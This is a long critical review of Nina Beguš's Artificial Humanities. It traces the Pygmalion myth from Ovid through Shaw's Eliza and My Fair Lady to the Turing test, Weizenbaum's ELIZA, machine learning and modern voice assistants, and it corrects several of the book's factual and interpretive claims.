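# Nina Beguš on the Pygmalion Myth and Talking Machines

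## Beguš's argument and the story from Ovid to My Fair Lady

Pygmalion is a sculptor in an old legend from Cyprus. He makes a figure of a woman, falls in love with it, and marries it after a goddess brings it to life. Poets, painters and film-makers have retold the story for two thousand years. In *Artificial Humanities*, the literary scholar Nina Beguš (2025) argues that it also influenced engineers. People who build talking machines have mostly made them resemble people, very often obliging women. Beguš thinks they did so partly because they had already learned from fiction what an artificial being was for.

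The University of Michigan Press published Beguš's *Artificial Humanities* in November 2025 as an open-access book. Beguš is a researcher and lecturer at Berkeley's Center for Science, Technology, Medicine & Society, and received her doctorate from Harvard's Department of Comparative Literature in 2020. In a Nautilus interview, *Making AI More Human*, she dates the idea to 2012, in the early days of Apple's voice assistant, Siri. She thought Siri was meant to feel like a relationship as well as provide spoken search.

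Beguš's central claim is that AI developed in a humanlike direction "partly because of our cultural conceptualizations of AI", and that novels, plays and films fed the excitement. This is a fairly modest claim, since "partly" allows for commercial and technical reasons too. Later in the same introduction she makes a bolder one, identifying the myth as the ultimate goal of language-based AI in the twentieth century. That would mean engineers were in effect trying to build Pygmalion's woman, which would take much more evidence to establish. In either case, she thinks the humanlike direction was a mistake. She calls the assumption that a talking machine should imitate a person the human model, and wants designers to treat AI as something nonhuman even when users can't help seeing a person in it. "Artificial humanities" is her name for the programme of bringing literature, history and the arts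 into that work.

Beguš uses "the Pygmalion paradigm" to mean the very wide family of stories in which someone makes or remakes a humanlike being and then desires it, controls it or comes to depend on it. She calls any artificial or remade woman in such a story a Galatea, after the name later writers gave Pygmalion's statue.

### Ovid's ivory woman

Later versions of the story borrow from Ovid's, which takes up some fifty lines in book 10 of the *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from about 8 CE. It starts with the Propoetides, women of Cyprus who deny that Venus is a goddess. Venus punishes them by making them the first prostitutes, and once they have lost the ability to blush, she turns them to stone. (Beguš repeats a scholar's remark that the grounds for the punishment are unclear, but Ovid does state the offence.) Pygmalion sees how they live, is disgusted by the faults he believes nature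 has given women, and stays single.

Then he carves a woman out of ivory, lovelier than any woman ever born, and falls in love with her. The statue is ivory throughout the poem, which Beguš mostly gets right, though her first chapter opens with a Pygmalion who works in marble. He brings the figure shells, birds and flowers, dresses it, and lays it on a couch. In Henry T. Riley's translation, which *The Statue's Tale* (2025) reprints, he "gives it kisses, and fancies that they are returned". He speaks to it and keeps touching it to find out whether it is flesh or ivory. He won't admit that it is ivory, and he worries that his grip will leave a bruise. This part of the poem is closest to Beguš's modern cases, because Pygmalion talks to the statue even though he made it himself and knows exactly what it is.

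At the festival of Venus, Pygmalion prays for a wife. He is too embarrassed to ask for the ivory woman, so he asks for someone like her. Venus understands what he means, and the flame on her altar leaps three times. At home he kisses the figure and finds it warm. The ivory gives under his fingers like wax in the sun, and he feels a pulse. She feels the kisses and blushes, as the Propoetides no longer could, then raises her eyes and sees her lover and the daylight at the same moment. Venus attends the wedding. Nine months later the couple have a child, Paphos, who gives the place its name.

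The woman has no name and never speaks, while Pygmalion does all the talking. Beguš points out that Ovid calls her woman, maiden, girl or ivory interchangeably, both before and after she comes to life, and never calls her a statue. Beguš reads the silence as part of the fantasy, in which the perfect wife for a man who dislikes real women has no opinions and so doesn't need speech or a name.

Ovid's source was Philostephanus, a Greek writer of the third century BCE whose history of Cyprus survives only in other people's reports. In his version, Pygmalion fell in love with a statue of Aphrodite. Ovid made Pygmalion the sculptor and had the statue come to life. Without those two changes, the story would seem to have little to offer anyone thinking about technology. Many medieval writers reversed the first change and had Pygmalion fall in love at first sight with a statue someone else had made.

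### How the statue got a voice

The statue starts to talk in eighteenth-century France, in André-François Boureau-Deslandes's *Pygmalion, ou la Statue animée* (1741), a philosophical tale about how mind could arise from matter. Still unnamed, she gradually acquires senses, movement, thought and speech. She asks what she is, what she was a moment ago, and why anyone pulled her out of nothingness. Later she tells her lover that what he calls pleasure has convinced her she exists.

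Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote his short play *Pygmalion* in 1762, and it premiered in 1770. The statue, Galathée, touches herself and says "Me." She then touches a piece of marble and says that this is no longer her. When Pygmalion kisses her hand, she sighs that this is her again. He answers with a few ecstatic lines, and the play ends.

Beguš puts weight on Pygmalion's answer, but she mistranslates it. She has him say "it's your soul", and takes the line as joining the human soul to the object he has made. The French, which she prints in an endnote, is "c'est toi seul", meaning "it's you alone". She makes a similar mistake with Agalméris, a name that one French comedy gave the statue. She derives it from *agalma*, which she glosses as the Greek for "soul", though the word means an offering or a statue. Her argument doesn't really depend on either reading, because a statue that says "me" three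 times, and gets the boundaries of "me" nearly right, is enough to start from.

Beguš uses philosophy to explain why this happened then, after more than seventeen centuries of silence. In the 1630s René Descartes argued that bodies, including human ones, are machines, and that people are set apart by reason, which they show through speech. He thought a machine might produce words when somebody touched it, but could never arrange them to answer whatever a person happened to say. John Locke added consciousness in 1689. He held that a mind is a store of ideas, and that the awareness that accompanies thinking makes each of us a self. Together, these ideas make talk the outward evidence of an inner life. On this view, a statue that only moves is a clever machine, whereas one that says "me" has a claim to be a person. Beguš thinks this also explains the statue's name, because only a being one can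 address needs a name.

This is plausible, and there is good reason to think Locke in particular mattered. Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, his leading French follower, built a treatise in 1754 around an imaginary statue that gains its senses one at a time, and French philosophers commonly used statues for this kind of thought experiment. But it can't be the full explanation, because people had imagined talking artefacts long before Descartes. Beguš herself mentions the bronze figures to which Daedalus gave voices in Greek myth, and the Brazen Head, a medieval automaton that answered questions. The silent-wife reading explains better than Locke does why people hadn't wanted this particular statue to talk, though the philosophers did change how much a few words from a statue would prove.

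The chronology is also messier than Beguš makes it. She writes that Rousseau's Galatea was the first to speak, but a few pages earlier she quotes Deslandes's statue, which spoke two decades before. Jean-Philippe Rameau's one-act opera-ballet of 1748 also gives the statue lines to sing. (Shakespeare's Hermione comes down from her pedestal and speaks in about 1611, but the play hints heavily that she was never stone.) Beguš also reports the classicist Meyer Reinhold's discovery that the name Galatea appears in a prose romance of about 1746 by Thémiseul de Saint-Hyacinthe. So her remark that the name and speech arrive together, which she calls "no coincidence", fits Rousseau's play but little else. It is still reasonable to make the looser claim that several French writers had the statue speak within about twenty years, and that Rousseau's version was the one people remembered.

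The name Galatea probably came from pastoral poetry, where it belonged to a stock flirtatious beauty, or from a sea-nymph elsewhere in the *Metamorphoses*. English writers took longer to adopt it, and it became standard only after W. S. Gilbert's comedy *Pygmalion and Galatea* in 1871. Gilbert's Galatea talks a lot but misses double meanings, and the audience laughs at her mistakes.

By then machines had entered the story. In *The Future Eve* (1886), the French novelist Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam has a fictional Thomas Edison build an android named Hadaly to replace a friend's disappointing fiancée, and Hadaly wins the friend over by talking to him. Beguš says the novel was clearly inspired by the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell had patented in 1876, and the phonograph, which the real Edison had invented a year later. That seems right, and it matters for her thesis, because in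 this case the machines came before the fiction.

### Speaking machines and the Bell family

Inventors had been trying to make machines talk for about a century before the telephone, usually by copying the mouth. Erasmus Darwin, the physician and grandfather of Charles, described a wooden mouth with soft leather lips, in which air from a bellows made a silk ribbon vibrate. Beguš points out that Erasmus stammered, as did some of his children, and she sees the device, like every Galatea, as an attempt to make up for a loss.

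Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Habsburg official better known for a fake chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside, spent decades on a machine that spoke French, Italian and Latin in a flat voice. Beguš says he finished it in 1804. That date can't be right, because Kempelen died in March 1804 and had published a book describing the machine in 1791. Her own sample of the machine's conversation also points to an earlier date. Between declarations of love and a proposal to go to Paris, the machine saluted "Leopoldus Secundus" as Roman emperor, and Leopold II reigned only from 1790 to 1792, so it was talking by the early 1790s at the latest. This matters a little for her story because it puts a working speaking machine within about thirty years of Rousseau's play.

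Charles Wheatstone built an improved version in the 1830s. In the next decade Joseph Faber toured Europe and the United States with the Euphonia, which he played from a keyboard. The keys moved a jaw, lips and tongue, a bellows served as the lungs, and an ivory reed served as the larynx. It could speak whole sentences in German, English or French, the last two with a German accent, and it sang "God Save the Queen". Sometimes Faber gave it the head of a man in Turkish costume and sometimes a woman's head. One American who saw it in 1845 had advised him to make it a woman, because a bustle would hide the machinery. The same writer described an earlier mechanical lady, with a heaving bosom, as something in the Pygmalion line. This is better evidence for Beguš than most of the parallels she draws herself, because it shows that at least one person who saw a real speaking machine in the 1840s thought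 of Pygmalion.

After Faber, Beguš turns to the Bells, three generations of speech teachers all named Alexander. She credits Joseph Henry, an American physicist who admired the Euphonia, with drawing the family's attention to it. Alexander Melville Bell saw both Faber's machine and Wheatstone's and challenged his sons to build one. Beguš adds that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone "as a result", but this leaves out years of other work, much of it on telegraphs. Melville Bell also devised Visible Speech, an alphabet whose symbols show the position of the mouth for each sound, which teachers used to teach deaf people to talk. Melville Bell's wife was hard of hearing, and Graham Bell's wife, Mabel, was deaf from the age of five. In 1895 Mabel wrote to her husband, "Your deaf mute business is hardly human to you." Beguš sees in this the Pygmalion attitude of a man so absorbed in a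 speech problem that he loses sight of the person who has it.

In the preface to *Pygmalion*, Bernard Shaw pays tribute to the phoneticians, including Melville Bell. His hero, Henry Higgins, owes most to another phonetician, Henry Sweet, and the play's working title was *The Phonetic Play*. Shaw may also have drawn on a comedy the eldest Bell published in 1847, in which a valet boasts of polishing his employers' manners, though Shaw scholars disagree about this.

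Beguš says that Shaw picked up on the new science of putting language into machines. The play's connection to phonetics is firmer than its connection to machinery, which is present but more in the background. Shaw had worked for the Edison Telephone Company in London as a young man. His stage directions give Higgins's laboratory a phonograph, tuning forks, a row of little organ pipes with a bellows, and a model of half a human head showing the vocal organs, a collection much like the parts of a Euphonia. He was so particular about how actors delivered his lines that one of them, Ernest Thesiger, told him he really wanted "loud-voiced gramophones".

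### Shaw's Eliza and the slippers

Shaw wrote *Pygmalion* in 1912. Higgins comes across Eliza Doolittle selling flowers in Covent Garden and boasts to Colonel Pickering, a fellow student of languages, that he could pass her off as a duchess. The next day she comes to his house to buy lessons, because she wants a job in a flower shop and nobody will hire her with her accent. Pickering offers to cover the costs if Higgins succeeds. Eliza's father arrives and accepts five pounds to let her stay. Higgins drills her for months. Her first outing in society goes comically wrong, but at a later, grander event she does so well that a rival expert takes her for a Hungarian princess.

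Afterwards the two men congratulate each other as though she weren't in the room. She throws Higgins's slippers at him, asks what will become of her, and leaves the house. In the last act he finds her at his mother's and tries, in his way, to get her back. He says he has grown used to her voice and face. She replies that he has recordings and photographs, and can turn the machine on when he is lonely: "It's got no feelings to hurt." He admits that he can't turn her soul on. She says she might marry Freddy, a young man who adores her, or teach phonetics for a living. Higgins, sure that she'll be back, tells her to order a ham and a Stilton cheese and to buy him some gloves and a tie. In the first published text she tells him to buy them himself and leaves.

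For Beguš, Eliza marks a break with earlier versions of the myth. Unlike a carved Galatea, she already has a body, a trade and a temper, and Higgins makes only her English. Language is therefore the centre of the performance, "for the first time in the history of Galateas". Hadaly also wins a man by talking, but she had to be built. Here, creation consists entirely of teaching a creature to speak, so the play is easy to read as a model for later machines. The other "first" Beguš identifies is that Eliza chooses to leave her maker. Gilbert's Galatea also leaves hers, but by turning back into stone.

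Shaw fought for this ending for many years and mostly lost. At the London premiere in 1914, Herbert Beerbohm Tree, who played Higgins, threw Eliza a bouquet before the curtain came down. Shaw then published a prose postscript explaining that she marries Freddy. The postscript is less triumphant than readers of Beguš might expect, since she describes an empowered woman whose independence is all but guaranteed. Eliza and Freddy do open a flower shop, but they are bad at business and need Pickering's money, and she keeps interfering in Higgins's housekeeping. Shaw is firm only in ruling out a romance between Eliza and Higgins, writing that Pygmalion's relation to Galatea is "too godlike to be altogether agreeable".

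Gabriel Pascal's 1938 film brought Eliza back to Higgins. He sits alone playing a recording of her old voice, she walks in, and he asks where the devil his slippers are. The musical *My Fair Lady*, which opened in 1956 and ran for 2,717 Broadway performances, kept the scene, and so did its 1964 film. Alan Jay Lerner, who wrote the words, left Shaw's postscript out of the published script and said he wasn't certain that Shaw was right. Beguš writes that Eliza "ended up fetching slippers", which slightly overstates the ending, because both films stop at the question, though they clearly lead the audience to expect that she will. This ending directly reverses Shaw's play, in which Higgins tells Eliza that a woman fetching a man's slippers is a disgusting sight, and that he thought better of her for throwing them.

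Beguš traces today's virtual assistants and social robots to this second Eliza. Shaw gave Eliza her independence, and Beguš argues that by taking it away, the adaptations set a course toward machines "as our dutiful servants". This is sharp criticism, and the recording strengthens it. In Shaw's play, Higgins will have to make do with the gramophone once Eliza has gone, while on screen she comes in and takes over from the machine. The historical claim is much weaker, because Beguš shows a resemblance but names no designer who had the slippers in mind. The servant's duties were also already in Shaw's play, where Eliza refuses the role. Higgins asks her to order a ham and buy him gloves and a tie, which Beguš herself calls typical tasks for a virtual assistant.

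## Teaching and testing a speaker: Higgins, Turing, ELIZA and machine learning

In the middle of Shaw's *Pygmalion*, before she refuses to be a servant, Eliza learns to talk like a duchess and has to get through a party without being found out. Beguš sees this part of the play as a model for much of later computing, including the Turing test, the chatbot ELIZA and the training of neural networks. The evidence is strongest for ELIZA, whose programmer explained in print that he took the name from the play. The link to Turing depends on what he may have read, and the link to neural networks is an analogy that Beguš sometimes treats as historical influence.

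### Eliza's two trials

Higgins first tries Eliza out on his mother's visitors. He orders her to keep to two subjects he thinks are safe, the weather and everybody's health. When Mrs Higgins asks whether it will rain, Eliza recites a forecast about a shallow depression moving slowly east. Freddy laughs, and she tells him she bets she got it right. The subject of health goes worse, because Eliza starts talking about an aunt who supposedly died of influenza but who she suspects was murdered, and then about the aunt's gin. She says "Not bloody likely" as she leaves.

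Eliza's accent holds up throughout. But Higgins has taught her sounds and a list of topics, and she doesn't know that people ask about rain just to be polite. Beguš counts this as a failed Turing test, which is strange, since none of the visitors works out that she sells flowers. They have no reason to suspect her, so they decide that these must be the new manners and that they themselves are old-fashioned. Beguš also says they are under the Eliza effect, the later term for people's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it talks.

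At an embassy reception some months later, Nepommuck, a former pupil of Higgins's who now works as an interpreter, listens to Eliza and announces that she is a fraud. Her English is too perfect, he says, "Only foreigners who have been taught to speak it speak it well." He concludes that she is a Hungarian princess. Higgins then tells the others the truth, that she is a London girl from the gutter whom an expert has taught to speak, but nobody believes him.

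Beguš treats this scene as part of the original play, but Shaw added it later. In the 1912 version, the third act ends soon after the visit to Mrs Higgins. The fourth opens with Higgins, Pickering and Eliza coming home from a garden party, a dinner and the opera, and the audience learns only from their talk that Higgins has won his bet. Shaw wrote the reception scene for the 1938 film and added it to the 1941 edition of the play. Beguš says that Eliza underwent the ordeal of the Turing test decades before Turing designed it. That is true of the weather forecast scene, but Nepommuck, the first actual examiner, appeared only twelve years before the test, in the age of the first computers. The later date doesn't hurt her case and may even help it a little, since a popular film would have been hard for Turing to miss.

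### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer, with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room tries to tell which is which by sending them typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what happens if a machine takes the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played. Typing hides the players' voices and the separate rooms hide their appearance, so the machine doesn't have to sound or look human.

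Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification. He also anticipated a version of Nepommuck's problem, in which a machine would give itself away by adding instantly and correctly. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is wrong by a hundred.

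Beguš says that Turing has the machine replace the woman, and she connects this with the history of women whose job title was "computer" before machines took over the work. But in Turing's first version of the game, the machine replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman. A few pages later he restates the game with the machine as A and "the part of B being taken by a man", so a man, not the machine, takes the woman's place. The first version supports a better gendered reading, because taken literally it requires the machine to do what Ovid's and Shaw's heroes do and produce a man's idea of how a woman talks. Most people since have ignored that version and asked only whether a machine can pass for a person.

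Beguš says machines have passed the Turing test "on a couple occasions or never", depending on how one interprets it. She mentions Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced a third of its judges in 2014 that it was human. Its makers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive gaps in its knowledge. She also counts Duplex, a Google assistant that booked a hair appointment in 2018. That seems too generous, because the person who answered at the salon wasn't trying to detect a machine, just as Mrs Higgins's visitors weren't trying to detect a flower seller.

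The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's three-player game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and today's chatbots are built on such models. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then said which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time.

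Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When told to pass as human but given no such character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama to 38. A version of ELIZA, which is sixty years old, scored 23 per cent. The models' command of English was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from playing a specific and fairly unimpressive person. This is good evidence for Beguš's view that passing as human takes a good deal of fiction, and it also suggests that Nepommuck was right about what gives a pupil away.

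### What Turing could have taken from Shaw

Turing's plan for building such a machine is closer to *Pygmalion* than the game is. He estimated that the program might need about a thousand million binary digits. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day could finish it in fifty years, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change the design.

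Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. Turing had tried this on one small machine, with limited success. He also noticed that a reward carries very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher would also need another way to communicate, such as orders in a simple language.

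Beguš writes that this is exactly what Higgins does with Eliza. Higgins does treat her as a child, but unlike Turing's child, which has nothing to forget, Eliza is a grown woman who already speaks one kind of English fluently, and he has to replace it. By the last act she says she is like a child who has moved to another country and forgotten her own language.

The two works share an argument about understanding, though. Pickering thinks that Eliza must understand what she is doing, while Higgins says she can't understand anything and compares her to a parrot. Turing points out that examiners already use oral questions to test whether students understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion", and he thinks a machine that could keep up with such questioning should get the same credit for understanding as a student. Later Higgins tells his mother that Eliza hasn't an idea he didn't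 put into her head. This is very nearly the objection that Turing takes from Ada Lovelace, the Victorian writer on computing, who held that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. Turing replies that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. By the end of the play, Higgins knows just as little about what is going on inside Eliza, and he reacts badly.

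None of this shows that Turing got the idea from Shaw. In the Nautilus interview, Beguš traces the Turing test "directly" to Eliza. She also writes that Eliza "served as an inspiration for the Turing test", but concedes a few pages later that "we have no evidence that Turing saw or read *Pygmalion*". Instead, she offers an argument from the literary scholar Lawrence Switzky. Turing loved Shaw's plays, and his letters show that he enjoyed *Back to Methuselah*, a cycle from the 1920s in which a scientist named Pygmalion makes an artificial man and woman. Switzky also hears Shaw's wit and "playful churlishness" in Turing's 1950 paper, and thinks Shaw was "almost certainly a guiding spirit" for it.

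Shaw therefore probably affected how Turing wrote, and may have affected what he thought about. But the evidence concerns a different play, *Back to Methuselah*, whose Pygmalion doesn't teach his creatures to speak well or try to pass them off in society. He thinks they can never be truly intelligent, and they turn murderous. If Turing took something from the play, it was most likely the question of whether a manufactured person could think, which he could have found in many other places.

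Descartes's argument that no machine could hold a real conversation is another possible ancestor of the test, and a much older one. Beguš notes that the philosopher Keith Gunderson connected this argument with computing as early as 1964. She also quotes Denis Diderot, who wrote in 1746 that he would call a parrot a thinking being if it could answer everything. Descartes, the oral examination and Turing's calculation about sixty programmers can together explain the test and the child machine without Eliza. Turing may still have had Eliza in mind, but Beguš should have reworded her claim to reflect her concession.

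### ELIZA and its teacher

Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, himself explained in *ELIZA* that he chose the program's name because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. Like Shaw's Eliza, he wrote, the program could "be made to appear even more civilized", and the relation of appearance to reality remained "in the domain of the playwright". Weizenbaum (1967) gave the same reason for the name in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*.

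ELIZA worked by matching patterns in what a person typed. Its script was a list of keywords, each with rules for taking a sentence apart and templates for a reply. Weizenbaum gives the example "You are very helpful". Reading from left to right, the program finds the keyword "you" and swaps it for "I", which leaves "I are very helpful". It then tries the keyword's first pattern, "I remind you of" with anything before or after it, which doesn't fit. The second pattern, "I are" with anything before or after it, does fit, and the program splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are", and "very helpful". The matching template is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part, so the program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same pattern fits, it uses another template to avoid repeating itself straight away.

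A few additions made this more convincing. Some keywords outranked others. "Everybody" beat "I", so if a user complained that everybody laughed at them, the program would ask whom in particular they had in mind. If it found no keyword, it could fall back on a stock remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's best-known sample, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had stored the earlier sentence because it contained "my" and used it because it found no keyword in "Bullies", though the question reads like insight.

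ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and Weizenbaum gives a practical reason. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Higgins wanted a similar conversation, in which ignorance wouldn't show, when he limited Eliza Doolittle to the weather and everybody's health. Weizenbaum's choice was better because a therapist can turn nearly any remark into a question, while Eliza Doolittle has to say something of her own.

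People "taught" ELIZA by editing its script, which was less like Higgins's teaching than the program's name suggests. Weizenbaum describes a person typing the word EDIT, after which the program stopped conversing and displayed its script. The person added or changed rules, and the conversation restarted with the new version. Beguš writes that ELIZA could learn to speak better "with feedback from its users", which sounds as though it improved by talking, but the program discarded nearly everything anyone typed to it. Weizenbaum hoped that a later program would learn from its conversations, and he partly admits in his remark about the playwright that this one was written rather than taught.

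He also had doubts about using conversation as a test. Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, which he called "a striking form of Turing's test". But he thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone said, and ELIZA couldn't. The title of his paper describes ELIZA as a program for studying communication between people and machines. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended to make a chatbot, and that the program's accidental fame hid its purpose. The original code was missing for over fifty years, and scholars are only now studying it, as *Reading ELIZA* describes.

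Weizenbaum took ELIZA's name and a joke about appearances from Shaw's play. The program's keywords, ranks and templates don't come from the play, so he could have built the same program without it.

### Higgins as a method of training

Modern neural networks do learn, and Beguš gives Higgins a part in each of the main kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, he is the person who labels the examples with the right answers. In unsupervised or self-supervised learning, the network finds patterns in unlabelled material, and she says Higgins is "already embedded" in the training. In reinforcement learning, he sets a goal, rewards whatever gets closer to it and punishes whatever doesn't.

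Reinforcement learning fits best. Beguš says that Higgins literally rewards Eliza with chocolates for correct pronunciation, although her illustration is a scene from the 1938 film. In the 1912 play, he uses the chocolates to tempt her to stay, before the lessons have begun. Supervised learning also fits well enough, since Higgins spends months telling her which sounds are right. The comparison with self-supervised learning doesn't really work. A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text and checking the guess against the text, so it needs no teacher, even if the teacher is described as embedded in the process.

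Beguš gives most attention to a fourth arrangement, the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator starts from random numbers and turns them into something like a picture or a snatch of speech. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples and the generator's imitations, and gives each one a probability of being real. Beguš casts the generator as Eliza and the discriminator as Higgins. The two networks play for a single score:

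min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real example, z is a set of random numbers, G(z) is the imitation that the generator makes from them, and D is the probability the discriminator assigns to an example being real. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability, and the second is high when it gives imitations a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by making imitations that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. If the discriminator gives every real example 0.9 and every imitation 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If the imitations become perfect, the discriminator can do no better than an interrogator in Turing's test who tosses a coin. It assigns 0.5 to every example, and the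 total falls to about −1.39.

The linguist Gašper Beguš has trained networks of this kind on recordings of speech. One of them, trained on words such as "suit" and "dark", produced "start", although its training data contained neither that word nor the sounds "st" together. Nina Beguš takes this as a sign that the generator invents as well as copies.

She admits that the generator differs from Eliza in one major way, since it never receives the real English data. It learns only from how the discriminator's scores change when the generator's output changes. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because Higgins teaches Eliza mainly by having her copy the correct English she hears all day from him, Pickering and the phonograph.

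Comparing Higgins to the discriminator raises another difficulty that Beguš doesn't mention. Higgins wants Eliza to pass, while the discriminator is trained to detect the generator's output. The discriminator also starts untrained and improves along with the generator, whereas Higgins is an expert from the first scene. Nepommuck would fit the role better if he told Eliza after each party which vowels had made him suspicious. Beguš comes close to this comparison when she says that the two networks work very much like the Turing test, and her analogy would be better without Higgins.

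Today's chatbots learn differently, and their training is more like Eliza's in Shaw's play, though Beguš doesn't make this comparison. In 2026 companies still begin by training a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage resembles how Eliza picked up her first English around Covent Garden, before Higgins taught her. It produces a system that can continue a text in almost any voice, including a flower seller's or a duchess's. The company then trains the network on examples of good replies, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This later training is like Higgins's lessons and unlike Turing's plan, because the pupil can already talk and the teacher tries to settle what sort of person she will sound like.

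*Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Higgins gives Eliza two safe topics without explanations, and this fails as soon as someone asks about the rain. He also never decides what Eliza is to be once she can speak. When his mother warns him and Pickering that they haven't thought about what will happen to Eliza afterwards, they tell her not to worry.

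## The speaker as companion and servant: chatbots, assistants and robots

By the end of Shaw's play, Higgins wants Eliza because he has grown used to her company and because he can't find anything or remember his appointments without her. Beguš thinks the makers of chatbots, voice assistants and robots have been trying to supply the same mixture of companion and servant, usually in the form of a woman. She has good evidence that people become attached to such machines, but more mixed evidence about where the designs came from.

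### The Eliza effect

Weizenbaum thought that explaining a program destroyed its magic, so he expected ELIZA to stop impressing people once they understood it. He explained it rule by rule in his 1966 paper and later described the therapist script as a parody, but people still confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

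This is the Eliza effect. The users who took ELIZA for a person were misinformed. The secretary's case is more interesting because she knew it was a program. Her case fits Beguš's description of the effect as "a fully Pygmalionesque experience", since Ovid's sculptor also remembers carving the ivory and still worries about bruising it.

The comparison is a good one, but the effect can be explained without a myth. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people treat computers and televisions much as they treat other people. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, even though it had no woman's name or sad story. Ovid may simply have noticed an existing habit. Beguš seems to accept something like this, since she told Nautilus that we can't inhibit anthropomorphism and shouldn't dismiss AI companions just because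 they seem bizarre.

Weizenbaum turned against this use of computers. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped that a program could treat many patients at once, but Weizenbaum argued that machines shouldn't replace people in work that calls for respect and care, such as therapy, nursing and the courts. He had named his program after Shaw's heroine, and in a 1977 essay, *The Last Dream*, he used the mythical Pygmalion as an archetype of scientific hubris.

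*The Eliza Effect*, an essay on the term's history, traces the name through the ELIZA program to Shaw's *Pygmalion* and criticizes its gendered assumptions. The name is also an odd one for the mistake of seeing too much understanding in something, since Higgins sees too little in Eliza.

Beguš's later case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 published his conversations with LaMDA, the company's large language model for dialogue. Its answers about religion, identity and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics convinced him that it was a sentient person. Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Beguš calls his belief a full-blown Eliza effect and says that we are all Lemoine to some extent.

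Lemoine's case differs from the secretary's because he believed that LaMDA was a person, whereas she could have wanted privacy without believing that of ELIZA. He decided whether something was a person by talking to it, and didn't care whether it had "a brain made of meat". This may be a bad criterion, but explaining how LaMDA works doesn't refute it. His colleague Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, is a better example of what Beguš has in mind. He dismissed Lemoine's claims, yet wrote that he too had felt he was "talking to something intelligent".

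### Siri, Google Assistant and Sophia

The comparison between Higgins's errands and Siri is an interpretation, which Beguš takes partly from Lawrence Switzky. He observes that Higgins depends on Eliza, his mother and his housekeeper much as people now depend on their phones. But Beguš documents that Apple wanted Siri to seem like a person. The company told users to talk to Siri "as you would to a person". In 2023, when a user asked about its favourite animal, Siri replied that software doesn't usually get to choose one, chose Yorkies, and asked for the user's favourite.

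Beguš adds that British assistants are more like Elizas than butlers. But when Apple launched Siri in 2011, the British version had a man's voice. Since 2021, Apple has asked new English-speaking users to choose a voice instead of giving them a woman's by default. Most assistants did start out female, so neither fact weakens her general point much, but they suggest that companies weren't following a very strict pattern.

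Google's designers wrote a fictional biography for the character played by Kiki Baessell, the actress who voiced Google Assistant. The character was from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, and had a degree in art history. She had won $100,000 on a children's edition of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and enjoyed kayaking. Beguš says this was all about passing as human. The biography is well documented, but the link to the Pygmalion myth is again Beguš's own. The designers wrote the biography to help an actress give a convincing performance, and novelists and advertisers also invent people without thinking of Pygmalion.

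Sophia, a robot that Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong built in 2015, comes closer. The company's head, David Hanson, modelled the robot's face on his wife and on Audrey Hepburn, who played Eliza in the film of *My Fair Lady*. The company's website once called Sophia "a real, live electronic girl". Its makers supply most of its words, and Beguš enjoys the coincidence that Marni Nixon secretly sang Hepburn's songs in the film. Hanson's choice of Hepburn is on record, but it is a guess that he chose her because she had played Eliza, since her face was famous long before the film came out in 1964.

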